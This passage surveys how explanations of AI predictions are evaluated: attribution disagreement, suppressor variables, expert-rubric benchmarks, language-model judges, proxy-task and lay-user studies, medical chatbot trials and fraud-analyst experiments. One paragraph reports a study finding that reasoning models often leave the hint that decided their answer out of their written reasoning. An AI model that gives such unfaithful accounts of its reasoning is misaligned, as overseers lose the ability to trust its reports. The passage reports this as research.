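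Explanations of the same prediction can also contradict each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often differed on which features mattered most and in what order. This is a problem for accountability because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a company that has to justify a decision could pick whichever explanation suits it. A customer refused by the company could not know that another method would have given her a different explanation. Measures of explanation quality also disagree, so a developer can choose one on which its own method scores well.

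Standardising on one method would not entirely remove the disagreement. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' comparison, the version that replaces missing features with zero got the best deletion scores, but its rankings differed from those of the versions that draw replacements from real data.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more basic limit on methods, such as Shapley values, whose contributions add up to the model's output and which explain the sum of two models by adding their explanations. For sufficiently flexible models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves near a particular case.

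Two fraud models could both score a purchase 0.3 at a typical address distance and 0.5 at the actual distance, and both could give distance a bar of +0.2. But at the actual distance, one model's score might still be rising while the other's is already falling. An analyst who wants to know whether a slightly longer distance would raise the score can't tell from the bar. The theorem does not rule out every use of attributions, since such differences can't arise in a simple enough model. It does mean that a developer should first decide what the analyst needs to know. In this case, the software could answer the analyst's question by changing the distance and running the model again.

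### A faithful explanation can still mislead

Some diseases are more common in people with high blood pressure but have nothing to do with age. Blood pressure rises with age, however, so a good model has to adjust for age. A reading of 150 might be normal for a patient of 75 and alarming for one of 25. Statisticians call age a suppressor here because it does not predict the disease on its own but makes blood pressure a better predictor.

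Haufe and colleagues reduce the problem to one line of algebra. Let Y be the thing to predict, let X₂ be unrelated to it, and let

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model adds X₁ and X₂, which recovers Y exactly. Shapley values and many other attribution methods assign importance to X₂. A doctor who sees a long bar beside "age" may then wrongly conclude that older patients are at greater risk.

A deletion test won't detect this. Removing X₂ makes the model's predictions much worse, so an explanation that ranks it highly appears faithful, and in one sense it is, since the formula contains X₂. But in the real data, whenever X₂ goes up by one, X₁ goes down by one and the model's output stays the same. The test breaks that connection, so it measures the model on cases that could not occur.

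Haufe and colleagues propose that attributions should have the "statistical association property", meaning that any feature given non-zero importance must be statistically related to what the model predicts. This requirement is reasonable if a doctor is going to compare the explanation with medical knowledge. It would be too strict for a developer who only wants to remove unused features, because the model would fail without the suppressor. Similarly, a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature, and the attribution doesn't show which.

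### The case for tests with known answers

The best argument for computed tests, from Haufe and colleagues, is that user studies can't establish whether an explanation is correct. A model may have found a real pattern that experts don't yet know about, so an expert could reject an accurate explanation. She could also accept a false one because it fits what she already believes. If thirty fraud analysts all find a chart convincing, the retailer still doesn't know whether the chart is right.

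As a remedy, they recommend using data for which researchers know the right answer in advance. Researchers can, for example, generate artificial purchases in which only the address distance and the account age are connected with fraud, and then count how often an explanation ranks those two features highest. In more realistic versions, researchers have added artificial lesions to real brain scans and recoloured parts of synthetic images, so that they know where the relevant information is. They can then tell whether a heat map highlights the wrong part of a scan without relying on anyone's opinion of it.

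A mismatch could come from the model, though, if it learned something other than the pattern the researchers planted. Simple mathematical examples like the one above avoid this problem because researchers can derive the best possible model and see exactly what it does, but their simplicity makes them very different from real fraud data. Haufe and colleagues accept that artificial data can only partially validate a method, and consider it especially useful for finding counterexamples. This fits the general pattern that a bad score is stronger evidence than a good one.

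Their proposal also involves users, starting with interviews, questionnaires and panels to find out what information each group needs. Researchers then turn those needs into a mathematical definition of a correct explanation, design a method to satisfy it, and test the method theoretically and on data with known answers. No formal test can establish that the definition matches what people wanted, so an explanation can pass every later test without giving the analyst the information they needed. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend that specialists from several professions agree on the definition.

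### Checking written reasons by changing the input

A written explanation has no list of contributions to rank, so researchers instead change one thing in the input and, if the model's answer changes, check whether the stated reasons mention it. For example, a researcher could take 100 purchases and add a note to each saying that a colleague suspects fraud. If the system switches its recommendation to "reject" in 40 cases but only 10 of those explanations mention the note, the disclosure rate is 25 percent. The other 30 explanations omit something that changed the result, even if every sentence in them is true.

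*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, put hints about the answer into test questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures are no guide to a system on sale now. But they show that a model can write long, careful reasoning and still omit what decided the answer.

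The test has weaknesses. A model's answers can vary from run to run, so researchers need repeated runs to be sure the change in the input caused the switch. They can also test only for influences they think of. An explanation that mentions the change isn't necessarily faithful, since the model might mention every unusual detail, whether or not it affected the answer.

When the text only restates an attribution chart in sentences, software can do a simpler check by comparing the sentences with the chart's numbers. This can show that the text matches the chart, but the text will repeat any errors in the chart.

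### Benchmarks that encode expert judgement

Faithfulness tests don't show whether a written explanation gives the kind of reasons a professional would want. Some recent benchmarks are meant to assess this with marking schemes written by experts.

The most elaborate is a benchmark of questions in finance and law from the data company Scale AI. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe how 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, many based on questions they or their clients would really ask. For each task an expert also wrote between 10 and 30 criteria, each with a weight from −10 to +10. A language model then judges whether the response meets each one, and the score is

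s = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a task has three desirable criteria worth 10, 7 and 3 and one undesirable criterion worth −8. A response that meets the first and third desirable criteria but also the undesirable one scores (10 + 3 − 8) / 20, or 0.25.

One category of criteria in finance, "Process Transparency & Auditability", covers whether the response provides formulas, reasoning steps, references or data so that another professional can review, reproduce or challenge the answer. Of all the scores discussed here, this comes closest to accountability, because it covers the material a supervisor would want. But the judge only checks that the material is in the text. The material may not show how the model got its answer, and the score is the same whether or not the firm has a supervisor who will challenge that answer.

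Akyürek and colleagues had independent experts review the criteria, and the experts endorsed 93.9 percent of them. They also compared the software judge they chose with two experts who graded the same responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The judge averaged 0.60 with the experts, and the experts scored 0.59 with each other. The software therefore agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but two qualified people still disagreed fairly often about whether a response met a criterion. In November 2025 the best scores on the hardest tasks were 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law, but those models are now old and the scoring method is of more lasting interest.

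PRBench's criteria apply only to the tasks they were written for. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) tried to write one set of criteria for each type of decision, so that software could score explanations of new cases without further help from experts. They covered seven tasks, including the prediction of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An AI research tool drafted each list of criteria from the literature, and specialists then corrected it. One criterion for sepsis is that age over 65 raises the risk.

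To score an explanation, a language model breaks it into claims, discards the irrelevant ones, and groups the rest under the experts' criteria. It scores each group 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. Each claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to, and the explanation's score is the average across all its claims, with discarded claims counted as 0. For example, the claim that a patient is at risk because she is 72 scores 1 on the age criterion, while the claim that a patient is at risk because she is 64 may score 0.5.

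Because the score is an average, an explanation that makes one perfect claim scores 1, while one that makes five perfect claims and one irrelevant remark scores 0.83, even though a doctor would probably learn more from the second.

Models tested in January 2026 did well where experts use clear criteria and less well in medicine. GPT-5.2-Pro scored about 0.90 on maps of matter in the universe but only 0.43 on sepsis with the same basic prompt. Havaldar and colleagues also found that explanation scores mostly had little or no correlation with correct answers. They infer that the models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. The models may instead have learned which factors a specialist expects to read about, regardless of what produced the answer. The benchmark can't distinguish between these possibilities because it measures how well the text matches the experts' list, not how the model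 works.

A fixed list also works poorly in the cases where an expert is most valuable. A list of fraud criteria might well omit the fact that students move into residences in September, because nobody had thought of it. An explanation that mentioned the student residence would then score lower for including the one observation that mattered. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that only a few experts checked each list. The more detailed validation used 35 examples, and the annotators were doctoral students in machine learning whom the experts had trained.

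### Language models as judges of explanations

An evaluation takes even less effort if it drops expert criteria and asks a language model to rate the explanations. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how far an explanation helps someone take the next step). The study prompted the model to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. This produced 17,252 sets of ratings, more than a study with people could feasibly collect.

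To validate the ratings, the researchers asked 48 online participants to rate explanations for one task, predicting whether a telephone customer would leave. The average human and model ratings had a correlation of 0.69 across four text explanations, each with eight ratings. Because this figure pools different criteria, it can be high even if people and the model disagree about which explanation is best, as long as both tend to give higher marks for clarity than for actionability. The correlation was 0.39 for clarity alone and −0.89 for actionability, where the model tended to give higher marks to the explanations people rated lower. A buyer choosing between explanations would need these separate correlations, but with only four data points they are very uncertain, as Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues say.

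The ratings of faithfulness are harder to defend. The judge receives a description of the task, the type of model, the prediction and the explanation, but does not run the model, so it cannot directly check whether the explanation is faithful. Its ratings barely correlated with the results of a deletion-type test (−0.13). They correlated strongly with measures of stability, but the researchers warn that this may only reflect a general difference between the two methods they compared. Simple logistic regression models got the highest faithfulness ratings, perhaps because the prompt named the model type and the judge had learned that such models are easy to interpret.

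A model told to answer as an end user can only predict how real users would respond. The end-user persona rated clarity lower than the developer persona did, as one would expect, but this result still needs checking against real users. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues propose the method for screening large numbers of explanations before human studies, where even rough ratings could save time.

### High marks for text that did not help

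*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether highly rated explanations improve decisions. A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned its Shapley values into short narratives. Such narratives had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study. In the new experiments, the same two language models, rather than people, made 2,730 judgments across five tasks. They always had the forecast and the input data, and some conditions also gave them the Shapley values, figures for the forecasting model's overall accuracy, or a narrative. Each comparison in the table below measures the effect of adding a narrative when the judges already had the Shapley values.

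| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with a placebo for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast moves when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
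| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The last two rows come from a single task, in which the judge had to decide whether a forecast was reliable. None of the improvements in the table was statistically significant, but the experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit or, for the task with five examples, a large one.

The placebo was a narrative about a different week. Judges who read it were about as accurate and confident as those who read the correct narrative. Both groups were slightly more confident than judges with no narrative, though the difference for the placebo group fell just short of significance. Since the irrelevant narrative did about as well as the correct one, judges can't have got much from the correct narrative's content.

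In the test with the clearest result, Lukassen and colleagues changed past electricity figures so that they no longer fitted the season, reran the model and had new narratives written. The narratives described the resulting Shapley values as if they made sense, and the judges' success at spotting these unreliable forecasts fell by half. A test that compared the narratives with the Shapley values would have found no fault, because the narratives correctly described what the model had done with the bad data.

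An average could have made the narratives look helpful. If 5 percent of forecasts came from corrupted data, the rates in the table would give an overall accuracy of 91.8 percent without narratives and 94.1 percent with them. Accuracy would rise because most of the forecasts would be reliable and the narratives made judges more likely to call forecasts reliable. A buyer who saw only the overall figure would choose the version with narratives, even though judges missed more of the failures when using it.

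Forecasting one household's electricity use is very different from diagnosis or fraud review, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were old models by 2026. Language models are also poor at some of the numerical checking in these tasks. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the gap between quality and usefulness would be larger with human readers, who tend to be more easily swayed by fluent prose, but they did not test human readers.

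## Experiments with stand-in users and simplified tasks

Most researchers who propose a way of explaining AI don't test the explanations on people, so they don't find out whether anyone understands them. Estimates of the share who do test them range from under 1 percent to about 20 percent. The participants are often students or online workers, not the professionals who would use the system.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

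Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, spent three months with a librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 English-language papers and preprints on explainable AI, leaving out reviews and workshop papers. A second search picked out the 253 whose title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "feedback" or "interview". The researchers read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest, or 0.7 percent of the original total, described a study with people.

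The remaining 109 papers used terms from human evaluation but did not carry out any human evaluation. Some claimed that their method was explainable by design, and others compared their method's output with labels that people had written earlier.

The 0.7 percent figure is almost certainly too low. The second search would miss a paper whose abstract said only "user study" or "we asked thirty doctors", and nobody read the 18,001 papers it left out. Suh and colleagues accept that such searches are imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 percent.

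The figure of about 20 percent that Rong and colleagues cite probably comes from Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated explanations with users. This is compatible with Suh and colleagues' percentage because they divide by a larger and less selective group, every paper with the relevant words in its title or abstract. That group includes scientific work that uses explanations to study natural mechanisms, which may not need a user test. But Rong and colleagues' own survey found 97 papers with user studies at just nine conferences in five years, which suggests that the count of 128 is a considerable undercount for the whole field over a decade.

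Some of the 128 studies are also weak evidence. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several included only two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare its explanations with obviously worse ones, such as explanations with grammatical errors.

Participants have to do more in studies of appropriate reliance, where they make decisions with the AI's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did and not only by what they said. The studies had an average of about 309 participants, and seven used a simulated AI system instead of a real one. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. Half of the studies listed this as a limitation. Most of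 what researchers know about appropriate reliance is therefore about novices.

### Guessing the AI's answer and making a decision

A simplified task would be a good substitute if it led developers to the same conclusions as the real one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this with 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong about six. For half of the meals, it explained its judgement by showing photographs of four similar meals with known fat content, and for the other half, by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

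In the first experiment, which used a proxy task, the researchers told 183 online workers the true fat content of each meal, showed them the explanation, and asked them to predict what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 online workers decided for themselves whether the meal was above the limit. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

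| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: would prefer to use this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real decision: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real decision: trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the real decision, people who saw similar meals were much better at rejecting wrong advice, but a developer who measured only performance on the proxy task would have concluded that the two explanations were equally good. The proxy task was also misleading about which explanation people would prefer when making decisions.

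When making real decisions, participants preferred the ingredient list, trusted it more and found it more helpful, but it made them more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. A developer relying on these ratings would have chosen the riskier explanation. Preferences in the proxy task would have led the developer to the safer one, but only by luck, since those preferences reversed once people were making decisions.

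Explanations improved decisions on average. Participants were right 46 percent of the time with no help, 68 percent with the recommendation alone and 74 percent with an explanation. But the AI was right 75 percent of the time, so participants who saw explanations would have done about as well by always following its recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because people had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but could ignore it when making a decision. In the proxy task, 61 percent of participants said the ingredient list took more thought. The researchers suspect that people in the second experiment avoided that effort by accepting the recommendation. These participants may also have assumed that an AI with a more demanding explanation was more competent.

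A third study gives this some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention. If so, a fraud analyst who is asked to think aloud may use a chart that she would normally skip.

Effort isn't the only possible cause of the mismatch, because the tasks differed in other ways. In the proxy task, participants knew the true fat content, and the explanations did not reveal the AI's recommendation. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the mismatch is unlikely to be due to chance. But they tested only two kinds of explanation, so the results show that a proxy task can mislead but not how often it does.

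Other research also gives reason to doubt ratings. In the user studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, explanations tended to make people feel that they understood the model better, but tests of their actual understanding gave mixed results. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, participants felt they understood both kinds of explanation equally well, even though one was much better at helping them reject wrong advice.

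### Lay people in place of experts

Online workers are plausible users of a nutrition app, because everyone eats, but they are less plausible substitutes for doctors. A study of skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. Orson Xu of Columbia University led the study, with co-authors including Tschandl, Daneshjou and Ghassemi, who is sceptical about explaining individual predictions.

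Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw images of similar conditions or an explanation written by a language model. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 percent when the AI was right, more than the other formats did. When the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy by 21.1 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for the prediction alone. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's medical engineering institute, IMES, reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

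Doctors reacted differently. The prediction alone improved their accuracy by 25.8 percent and the prediction with a written explanation by 17.7 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring doctors' confidence closer to whether they were right. MIT IMES reports that wrong advice did not mislead doctors, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's department, says the effect of wrong advice fades sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

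A developer who had tested these explanations only on lay people would have overestimated the danger to doctors and missed the improvement in their confidence. The two groups had different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference between them is due to expertise. Lay people chose between melanoma and an ordinary mole, while doctors had to come up with possible diagnoses for a range of skin diseases. Researchers would have to give both groups the same cases and the same question to isolate the effect of expertise.

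The two groups may also disagree about which explanations are good. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five physicians and ten lay people rated medical answers from three chatbots. The physicians saw clear differences, rating ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm. The lay people rated all three chatbots favourably, with little difference between them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be the ones lay people found harder to understand. With only 15 raters these results are tentative, but the lay ratings would have given a hospital little basis for choosing between the chatbots.

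A second small study appears to show experts and lay people disagreeing about which answers are more accurate. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared answers from fixed templates and from a language model to questions that people had asked about predictions of credit and diabetes risk. On a scale of 1 to 5, nine experts rated the factual correctness of the templates at 4.54 and the language model at 3.82. Eleven lay people gave the templates 3.59 and the language model 3.79.

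However, the difference between lay people's ratings is small enough to be chance, so the study does not establish that they found the language model more accurate. Agreement within each group was also barely above chance. Feustel and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For factual correctness, alpha was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among lay people, even when calculated from only the three raters in each group who agreed most.

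The result was clearest for explanations based on Shapley values, where the experts gave the templates 4.55 for correctness and the language model 2.35. The researchers had flipped the bars in the chart so that positive bars pointed towards a good outcome, and the language model sometimes misread them despite its instructions. Lay people also gave the language model a lower average for correctness on these explanations, but still preferred its answers. The nine experts specialised in AI, not lending or diabetes, so the study can't show what a loan officer or doctor would have noticed.

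Stand-ins also have less at stake. Buçinca and colleagues paid each worker five dollars for a set of decisions about meals, whereas a fraud analyst who makes a mistake can lose her employer's goods. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people rely less blindly on AI when the benefit of a right answer is large, such as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email. That would make online workers look more careless than professionals. But Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people avoided effortful thinking even when diagnosing patients, so researchers can't assume that professionals will be more careful and adjust the results accordingly.

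### Real and simulated users of medical chatbots

The largest test of whether a model's score predicts what people achieve with it had 1,298 participants in the UK. Bean and colleagues published the study in *Nature Medicine*, and Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) summarises it. Participants read medical scenarios and had to identify the condition, such as gallstones or anaemia, and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their usual resources, such as a search engine.

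When tested without participants, the models identified the condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in under 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group. In the 30 conversations that the researchers read, participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

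These participants were closer to the intended users than the lay people in the skin study, since the public would use such a chatbot directly. But they were not ill, so they were still stand-ins for patients. Someone with real stomach pain can check where it hurts and has more reason to read the answer carefully. The study also did not test explanations, and its participants had less knowledge to check the advice against than a doctor would have. It shows that a model can score 95 percent on a set of cases and still leave its users no better off than people with a search engine.

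Having a second language model play the patient is cheaper than testing 1,298 people, but Bean and colleagues concluded that such simulated conversations did not predict the difficulties people had. A larger comparison outside medicine, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), helps explain why. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same AI agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong. Many also gave the agent more favourable ratings than people did.

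A simulated patient with these habits might volunteer in her first message that the pain started after a fatty meal, which a real patient might never think to mention. The agent could then seem better at getting information from people than it is. Experiments that use language models to rate explanations or make decisions with them call for similar caution, because the simulated reader may be more patient, or more easily pleased, than an analyst with a queue of purchases to review.

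### Splitting the 61-point gap

The difference between the models' 95 percent alone and the participants' 34 percent is 61 points. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, tried to work out where these points went. They treat the gap as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption that the benchmark makes and real use breaks:

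R_D − R_B = Σ Γₐ

R_B is performance on the benchmark, R_D is performance in use, and Γₐ is the contribution of assumption a. Each contribution was estimated by changing one assumption at a time and recording how far accuracy fell.

| What the test includes | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's complete description in one message | 95% | |
| A patient's own description in one message | 83% | 12 points |
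| A conversation between patient and model | 64% | 19 points |
| The patient's own answer after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

A patient with gallstones might write only that her stomach hurts, while a doctor would include where the pain is and when it comes on. In a conversation, she might reveal her symptoms one at a time, and the model might give a diagnosis before she mentions the important one. Even if it names gallstones, it might also mention indigestion, and she might choose that explanation instead.

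A better benchmark could include the first two problems by testing the models on messages and conversations collected from real patients. This would have lowered the score from 95 percent to a much more realistic 64 percent, so Raman and colleagues think that better benchmarks could close about half of the gap. Learning about the last 30 points requires observing what people do with the advice.

The reason for those 30 points is less clear. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, attributes them to whether patients follow the model's advice. But the 34 percent is the share of cases in which participants identified a relevant condition. Participants might have rejected the right answer, forgotten it, or failed to pick it out from several possibilities. These failures call for different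 remedies, such as a clearer final message for people who can't tell which condition the model ranks as most likely.

The contributions of 12 and 19 points also depend on the order of the steps. For example, if conversations with complete medical information had been 90 percent accurate and the researchers had introduced conversation first, it would have accounted for only 5 of the 31 points and the patients' descriptions for 26. Raman and colleagues describe the split as approximate and warn that numbers from a single study may not carry over to others.

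The gap also depends on what researchers measure. It was only about 12 points for the course of action, which arguably matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. The gap was smaller partly because the models had done much worse on that question to begin with.

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are old models, and Raman and colleagues reanalysed the existing results without testing newer ones, so we don't know whether newer models would change the result. The models already identified the right condition in 95 percent of cases, which means better medical knowledge could add at most five points to the benchmark score. A newer model could still help patients much more if it asked about missing symptoms or stated its conclusion more clearly. These improvements would hardly change the benchmark score, because the doctor's description already contains all the symptoms and no patient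 has to understand the conclusion.

None of the three drops applies directly to a fraud analyst. The retailer's model takes its data directly from the purchase record, so it doesn't depend on her to describe the case, and she knows more about fraud than most patients know about gallstones. She can still misread the advice or reject it when it is right, so the retailer has to measure how well she uses it.

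### What stand-ins are good for

Experiments with stand-ins are cheap. At the rates Buçinca and colleagues paid, all 313 people they recruited online would have cost less than $1,000. Researchers can therefore afford to compare many versions of a screen or repeat a surprising result, which they can seldom do with doctors.

These experiments are most useful for testing general ideas about why people use advice well or badly. For example, people may think harder about a recommendation if they have to commit to their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which this arrangement led to the most accurate decisions of any tested. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports a result from the skin study that is consistent with this idea. People relied more on the AI when they saw explanations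 before forming their own view. A retailer would have good reason to include a screen that asks for the user's own answer first in a trial with analysts, although these results don't show whether analysts would have time for the extra step.

Stand-ins can also expose weak designs early, provided the weakness doesn't depend on expertise. If a third of online workers think that a red bar means lower risk, the developer should change the chart before any analyst sees it. But if the workers fail because they don't know why a thief would use a different shipping address, the chart may be fine. The written explanations in the skin study misled lay people badly, but a developer who removed them for that reason would have taken away information that helped doctors judge when to be confident.

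Simulated users can do some of this screening even more cheaply. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends them for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models, as long as researchers check how closely the simulated users match real ones. A developer with forty versions of an explanation could use simulated readers to cut them to ten and online workers to cut them to three, then test those three with analysts. The best version for analysts may be among the thirty-seven rejected, so it makes sense to test a few of those with analysts too.

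## Experiments with professional fraud analysts

Three professional fraud analysts have tested the six-bar chart twice, on real purchases from the same large online retailer. Explanations seemed to help them in the first test, but the benefit disappeared in the second, when conditions were closer to their normal job. A third study used a larger and more mixed group of people to compare eight ways of computing the explanations.

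Researchers at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, took part in all three studies. The studies are not independent of each other, because they share several authors and a style of screen, and the first two used the same three analysts. This matters more than Feedzai's interest in reporting that explanations work, since the results were mostly unfavourable.

### The first study

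Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 purchases, half of them frauds, from the review band, where the model's predictions are uncertain. The analysts could only approve or reject each purchase. They reviewed 200 purchases with the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's risk score added, then 900 with the score and an explanation.

The explanations came from three methods, 300 from each. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for models built from decision trees. LIME fits a simple model to the fraud model's behaviour around a single purchase. TreeInterpreter follows the purchase through the trees and adds up how each feature changes the score along the way.

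| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest orders refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

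Half the purchases were fraudulent, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and analysts who saw the score did barely better. Adding an explanation to the score raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points, but analysts were most accurate when they saw neither. Someone who compared only the score with the explanations would miss this and conclude that explanations help.

Even the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues chose the sample size for the explanation stage to detect differences of 15 points, so they would probably have missed a real improvement of six points.

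They also gave all three analysts some of the same purchases to see whether they would agree, since a retailer wants similar customers to get similar decisions. Agreement was no better than chance with the score alone (a kappa of −0.02), an odd result for which the researchers give the small shared set as one possible reason. Agreement was highest with LIME (0.53), although the analysts liked LIME least. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features and put the same feature in 90 percent of its charts, so the analysts may have agreed because they kept seeing the same bar.

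### Making the experiment more like the job

Amarasinghe and colleagues used the same retailer, model and analysts, but with purchases the analysts had not seen. This time 15 percent of the purchases were frauds, the real rate in the review band. Each condition had 500 purchases. The analysts could also escalate a purchase, as they do at work, and the researchers counted an escalation as a correct decision that took ten extra minutes.

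The study also included two controls. In one, the chart showed features picked at random from the model's full list. In the other, it showed facts that have nothing to do with fraud, such as the customer's middle name, the seconds on the timestamp, or whether the price contained a 4, each coloured red or green at random. If real explanations helped only because any chart makes people look more carefully, the control charts would help too.

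The biggest change was to the measure of success. Accuracy treats a missed fraud of $20 and a missed fraud of $2,000 as equally bad, and treats both as no worse than refusing an honest customer. The retailer doesn't see it that way, so the researchers calculated how much money the analysts' mistakes would cost. They call the result percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring in. It can be written as

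regret = [ (β + δλ) × R + α × F ] / [ (1 + λ) × H ]

R is the total value of the honest orders that the analyst refuses, F is the total value of the frauds she approves, and H is the total value of all the honest orders. The Greek letters set the prices of the mistakes:

- α is the cost of a missed fraud, as a multiple of the order's value.
- β is the chance that refusing an honest buyer loses the sale.
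- δ is the chance that it loses the customer for good.
- λ is the customer's expected future spending, as a multiple of this order.

Suppose two analysts each review eight honest orders of $100 and two frauds, one of $50 and one of $400. The first analyst approves the $50 fraud, the second approves the $400 fraud, and both get everything else right, so both are 90 percent accurate. Assume that a missed fraud costs its face value (α = 1) and that future spending is ignored (λ = 0). Perfect decisions would bring in $800, so the first analyst has a regret of 50/800, or 6.25 percent, and the second has a regret of 400/800, or 50 percent.

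In the study, α was 3, β was 0.5, δ was 0.1 and λ was 3. Missing a fraud therefore costs three times the order's value, while refusing an honest order costs 0.8 times its value. At these costs, the two analysts' regrets are 4.7 and 37.5 percent. A third analyst who catches both frauds but refuses one honest buyer is also 90 percent accurate, and her regret is only 2.5 percent.

Some of these values are rough. The researchers based λ on how often customers came back and α on conversations with the analysts, but β is a guess, because the data didn't show how many refused buyers tried another card. They therefore repeated the comparison with many other combinations of values, including α from 1 to 6 and λ from 0 to 5. None produced a significant difference in regret between conditions.

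### The benefit disappears

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest orders refused | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
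| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
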